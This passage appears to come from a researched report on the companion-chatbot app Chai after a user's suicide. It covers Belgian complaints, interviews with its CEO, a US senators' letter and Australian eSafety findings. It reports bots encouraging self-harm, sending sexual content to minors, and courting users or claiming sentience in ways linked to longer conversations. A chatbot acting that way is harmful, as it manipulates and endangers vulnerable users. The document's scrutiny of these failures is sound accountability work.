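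People who already had Chai on their phones could keep using it. The company lost potential new users, which gave it a strong reason to satisfy Apple and Google, but the removal did not protect anyone already talking to a harmful bot. Only Chai could do that, by changing the model or deleting the character.

By 25 October, the app was back in Apple's store. PiunikaWeb had no news that day of the Android version, which later became available again. It also mentioned no conditions for the return to Apple's store. Without published conditions, outsiders could not tell whether Apple had required better screening, faster handling of complaints or only the removal of the bots that The Times had found.

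In February 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that reviews the privacy of consumer apps, reported "some pretty disturbing content" on Chai and warned its readers about "weird and creepy chatbots". This reviewer's impression does not establish that the bots were dangerous. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) reported that, over a year after the app's removal, people could still give a Chai bot personality traits such as "toxic" or "violent". Many of them may have wanted a villain for a story, and a toxic character does not necessarily harm a user who asked for one. But the June screening was supposed to discard bots that behaved antisocially, and Chai was still letting users choose such traits. The company did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

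## Complaints, regulators and Beauchamp's later statements, June 2023 to 2026

Belgian authorities had received two complaints about Chai before The Times published its investigation in October 2023. Pierre Dewitte and Mieke De Ketelaere, who had both criticised the company in the press that spring, sent the first to the country's data protection authority on 15 April. The second went to the economy ministry's contact point for consumer protection on 3 June.

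In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained why the complainants didn't wait for the EU's AI Act. The law was still in draft, he expected no enforcement before 2026, and the draft did not class companion chatbots as high-risk. He thought existing law already required companies to look for dangers before releasing a product. The complainants chose Chai from several similar companies because it relied on outside developers and rewarded them "when they optimise engagement rather than safety". Chai did publish a ranking of its most popular bots, based on user engagement and average conversation length.

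### The data protection complaint

Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks of handling personal data, including physical harm, so a suicide can be relevant to a privacy regulator. The complainants found no sign that Chai had made such an assessment. Citing Vice's test, they called the crisis message a one-off and "apparently ineffective" patch.

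Under this argument, the regulator would only have to establish that Chai had failed to examine a foreseeable danger. It would not have to decide the hardest question in the case, whether Eliza caused Pierre's death. The evidence was indirect, though. It rested partly on what Chai's privacy policy left out, and a company can assess a risk without publishing the result. The complainants asked for an investigation, which was the only way to settle the matter.

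Other breaches were easier to demonstrate. The privacy policy listed several possible legal grounds for using people's data without specifying which applied to what. It gave no fixed period for keeping the data and did not mention that Chai processed the conversations themselves. Dewitte quotes Beauchamp acknowledging on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy because it was a small team committed to building the best product.

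The complainants also argued that Chai had no valid way to obtain consent from minors. Both app stores rated Chai for ages 17 and over, but Rialan had told a Cambridge newspaper in October 2022 that its users were "mostly teenagers". When a conversation turned sexual, the app asked users to confirm that they were adults by switching on explicit content, but did not verify their age. In one test, the bot did not change its behaviour when the user said they were 13. Italy's data protection authority had banned Replika, another companion app, over similar failings in February 2023.

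On 5 April, the complainants had recorded the data that Chai sent from an iPhone. They found advertising trackers, some of which transmitted details such as the phone's exact location, its battery level and a unique advertising number. They tested only one phone in one place, but that was enough to show that the trackers existed.

Dewitte and De Ketelaere's weakest argument was that EleutherAI might share legal responsibility with Chai because it would benefit from the users' data. EleutherAI probably never received Chai's conversations, since a company can run an open-source model on its own computers without sending anything back to the model's maker. They held Chai responsible whether or not EleutherAI was.

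They asked the authority to restrict Chai's use of personal data, at least temporarily, make the company comply with the GDPR, and fine it. They also wanted a common European position because similar apps were appearing all the time. They did not want a ban on generative AI, which they described as a formidable tool.

### The consumer complaint

*Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) treats the app as an unsafe product. Under Belgium's Code of Economic Law, producers must ensure their products are reasonably safe in normal or foreseeable use. No technical standard for chatbots existed, so the complainants relied on European Commission guidelines, which call for a risk assessment before sale and, for AI systems, protection of users' mental and physical integrity.

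They also accused Chai of misleading consumers. The company advertised its bots as friends, but neither its website nor the app stores adequately warned that the bots could send false, sexual or violent messages. They considered this danger one of the product's main characteristics, which a seller must disclose. They asked for an investigation and suggested that the economy minister might take measures against the app.

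The product-safety argument suits the Belgian case better than the privacy argument because it deals directly with what the bots wrote. The complainants stated as fact that the chatbot had contributed to a suicide instead of directing the user to help, but they did not discuss the crisis message Chai had introduced two months earlier. A regulator judging the product as it stood in June would have needed to know whether that message worked.

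### The Belgian investigation

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai that July. It attributed the investigation to Dewitte's complaint but did not name the authority. This was probably the data protection authority, because the complainants had sent it sexually explicit chats as evidence, and the Post printed one such chat from the complaint. The Post reported no findings or penalties.

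The Post calls the dead man a Dutch father of two, whereas La Libre, writing about the same case, called him Belgian. Dewitte and De Ketelaere refer to "the suicide of a Belgian citizen" encouraged by Eliza, and the Post names the same bot and complainant, so "Dutch" is almost certainly a mistake.

Dewitte told the Post that the business model gives companies a reason to make companion apps "addictive". He said that making the bots "a bit spicier" kept people in the app and that "People get hooked." Chai's 2023 experiments support this charge for the length of conversations, but less clearly for retention. eSafety notes in its guide to the app that some bots message offline users and ask them to return, which is hard to explain as a response to what the user wants at that moment.

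### Beauchamp's account in 2025

A few weeks later, Beauchamp talked to Latent Space for an hour and a quarter. Neither he nor his two hosts mentioned the Belgian death. He said the app had 1.4 million daily users and that a typical session lasted 90 minutes and might include 150 messages. The Post had put average use at 72 minutes a day in September 2024.

Beauchamp considered this time well spent. He said people feel lazy after swiping through TikTok for 40 minutes, but those who talk to an AI take part in something and feel no remorse. He pointed to the grateful users with depression or eating disorders and thought there was "something intrinsically healthy" about the interaction.

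Some users probably benefit. A 15-year-old in Slovakia told The Washington Post that she used Chai and Character.AI four or five times a day, partly for "therapy", and found the bots comforting when she was alone or felt unsafe. She was too young for Chai, however, and said she also used it for explicit content. A company is also more likely to hear from grateful users than from those who quit in distress or died.

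According to the interview, Chai had come to judge its models by showing users two replies from different models and asking which was better. About 5,000 comparisons produced a ranking, and the company tested 20 to 50 models a day. Each test took about three hours, compared with 30 days for the old retention tests. Beauchamp preferred this method to automatic tests because "humans know what they want".

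That is a poor way to detect harm that builds up over weeks, though it is a good way to find out which joke is funnier. A user in despair may well prefer the reply that agrees with him. When a host pointed out that some people came for therapy and others for role play, Beauchamp answered that tastes are so alike that optimising for everyone together works very well. Like Chai's 2023 count of unsafe words, a ranking for the whole audience gives little weight to a small group of suicidal users.

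Beauchamp did mention a safety test. He said Chai had used a safety filter when comparing models because users find a model funnier when it swears, so it can win without being better. Within a month, he said, the company no longer needed the test because "the issue has been addressed". From the context, the issue was bad language and other content unsuitable for families, which is easier to fix than a bot's response to a suicidal user. Chai later told the Australian regulator that it was using a "family friendly score" in the summer of 2025, so it had either kept a similar test or brought one back.

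Beauchamp told Latent Space that language models were good at storing and retrieving knowledge but weak at reasoning, and that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, was further off than people had thought. His doubts about their reasoning now look mistaken, because models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics and can complete programming work that would take an expert a full day.

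### What keeps people talking

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that long conversations are a sign of satisfaction. The researchers studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. They used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion or the chatbot claimed to have feelings, and checked a sample by hand.

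They then compared how long conversations continued after different kinds of message, accounting for how far into the conversation each message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer.

The sample was small and included only people who reported harm, so it cannot show how common such conversations are. OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, and the labelling model agreed only moderately with the human checkers. The researchers also stress that they found a correlation, so affectionate messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed may draw more affection from the bot.

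The second possibility could still be a problem for Chai, because a reward model trained on whether users reply also learns from correlations. It could come to favour declarations of love even if they are not the reason users stay. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai now generated 16 replies to choose from, four times as many as in 2023, which gives the reward model more influence over what the user reads.

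Moore and colleagues also examined 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Several people had repeated crises while chatting, and the researchers suggest that helpline numbers may not be enough for everyone.

### The senators' letter

On 2 April 2025, the US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp about the safety of young users. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), mentions at least two people who had died by suicide since 2023 after long conversations with chatbots. It identifies only one of them, as a 14-year-old boy. According to the Post, he had been using Character.AI.

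The senators asked what safety measures Chai had introduced, when, and what evidence it had that they worked. Chai had announced several measures since 2023 but published little evidence about their effect on users at risk. The senators also asked what data the company trained its models on, who made its safety decisions, how many people worked on safety, and how it looked after staff who had to read disturbing material. They requested prompt written answers but set no deadline.

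### What Chai told the Australian regulator

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI, which faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they failed to answer. The questions covered 1 July to 30 September 2025. eSafety published its findings on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026). The findings rely on what the companies reported, because eSafety did not test the apps itself.

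eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their prompts, meaning the messages they typed. Yet Chai told the regulator that when a message showed an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". If those resources included a helpline, Chai was directing at least some users to support. But Chai also described this model as one trained to tell users that their message was inappropriate, which a suicidal person could easily take as a rebuke. The findings do not resolve the contradiction.

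They also do not mention the 2023 crisis message, which was supposed to supply a helpline link in this situation. Chai may have dropped the message, or kept it in a form that the regulator did not count as directing users to support. Neither eSafety nor Chai has reconciled the two accounts.

Chai's checks on its models were also incomplete. The regulator gives the figures as shares of all the models behind the app, and these shares are consistent with a total of nine models.

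| What Chai checked for harmful content | Checked | Not checked | Left to an outside partner | Check not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 33% | 22% | 11% | 33% |
| Models' outputs | 22% | 11% | – | 67% |

Chai therefore seems to have checked the outputs of two of the three relevant models. On the models it hosted, Chai screened outputs with a reward model, the kind of tool it had first used to prolong conversations. An outside partner hosted the third model and screened what users typed, but not the model's replies. The findings do not show how many conversations this model handled, so the gap could have affected very few users or a large share of them.

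Chai said it chose not to use sentiment analysis, which tracks whether a person's messages are becoming more negative, because it considered the technique unsuitable for "fiction storytelling". Instead, it tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation. The objection is reasonable, since someone writing a tragedy is not necessarily unhappy. But one person in the study by Moore and colleagues started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that a character was real. A system that responds only to a clear intention to self-harm would also have missed most of what La Libre described.

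The equivalent of 6.5 people worked on safety at Chai, including moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. In the three months, the company confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide, 504 about pornography and eight about the sexual exploitation of children. The 28 reports are a poor measure of how often bots encouraged self-harm, because a user drawn in by a bot is unlikely to report it.

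Chai took no action against users it found to be under age. According to an eSafety survey, 1% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used the app, which would be about 25,000 children. Chai also gave no warning to people who asked its bots for child abuse material, and did not say that it reported such material to the authorities.

Other answers suggest progress since 2023. Chai said it attacked its models before every release to look for weaknesses, and retrained its safety classifiers when it found any. It said it also filtered harmful conversations out of its training data, which was not part of the retraining described in its June 2023 safety paper.

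### Chai's measures in 2026

Chai reported three improvements after receiving the notice. It had upgraded its system for user reports, was introducing a way to refuse and redirect users' messages about self-harm or child abuse in real time, and stopped offering free chats in Australia from 8 March 2026. New Australian codes covering companion chatbots came into force the next day. eSafety says the codes require these services to keep sexually explicit material from children and to provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

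A subscription will deter some children, but it does not verify anyone's age. By September 2026, eSafety was describing Chai as a paid service with a free trial, which makes the subscription even less of a deterrent.

By June 2026, Chai Research promised in *Urgent Help and Support Services* that the app scans every user message for self-harm content as it arrives. If it finds any, the system refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer, and a user who expresses an intention to self-harm receives a notification with crisis services. This goes well beyond what Beauchamp described in 2023, when the helpline text appeared underneath whatever the character had written, and is much closer to what De Ketelaere had asked for, a bot that stops when suicide comes up.

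As Chai describes it, the scan checks the user's messages, so it would not detect a character raising the subject first. eSafety still calls the app "uncensored" and warns that sexual and violent content may appear in chats without the user asking for it.
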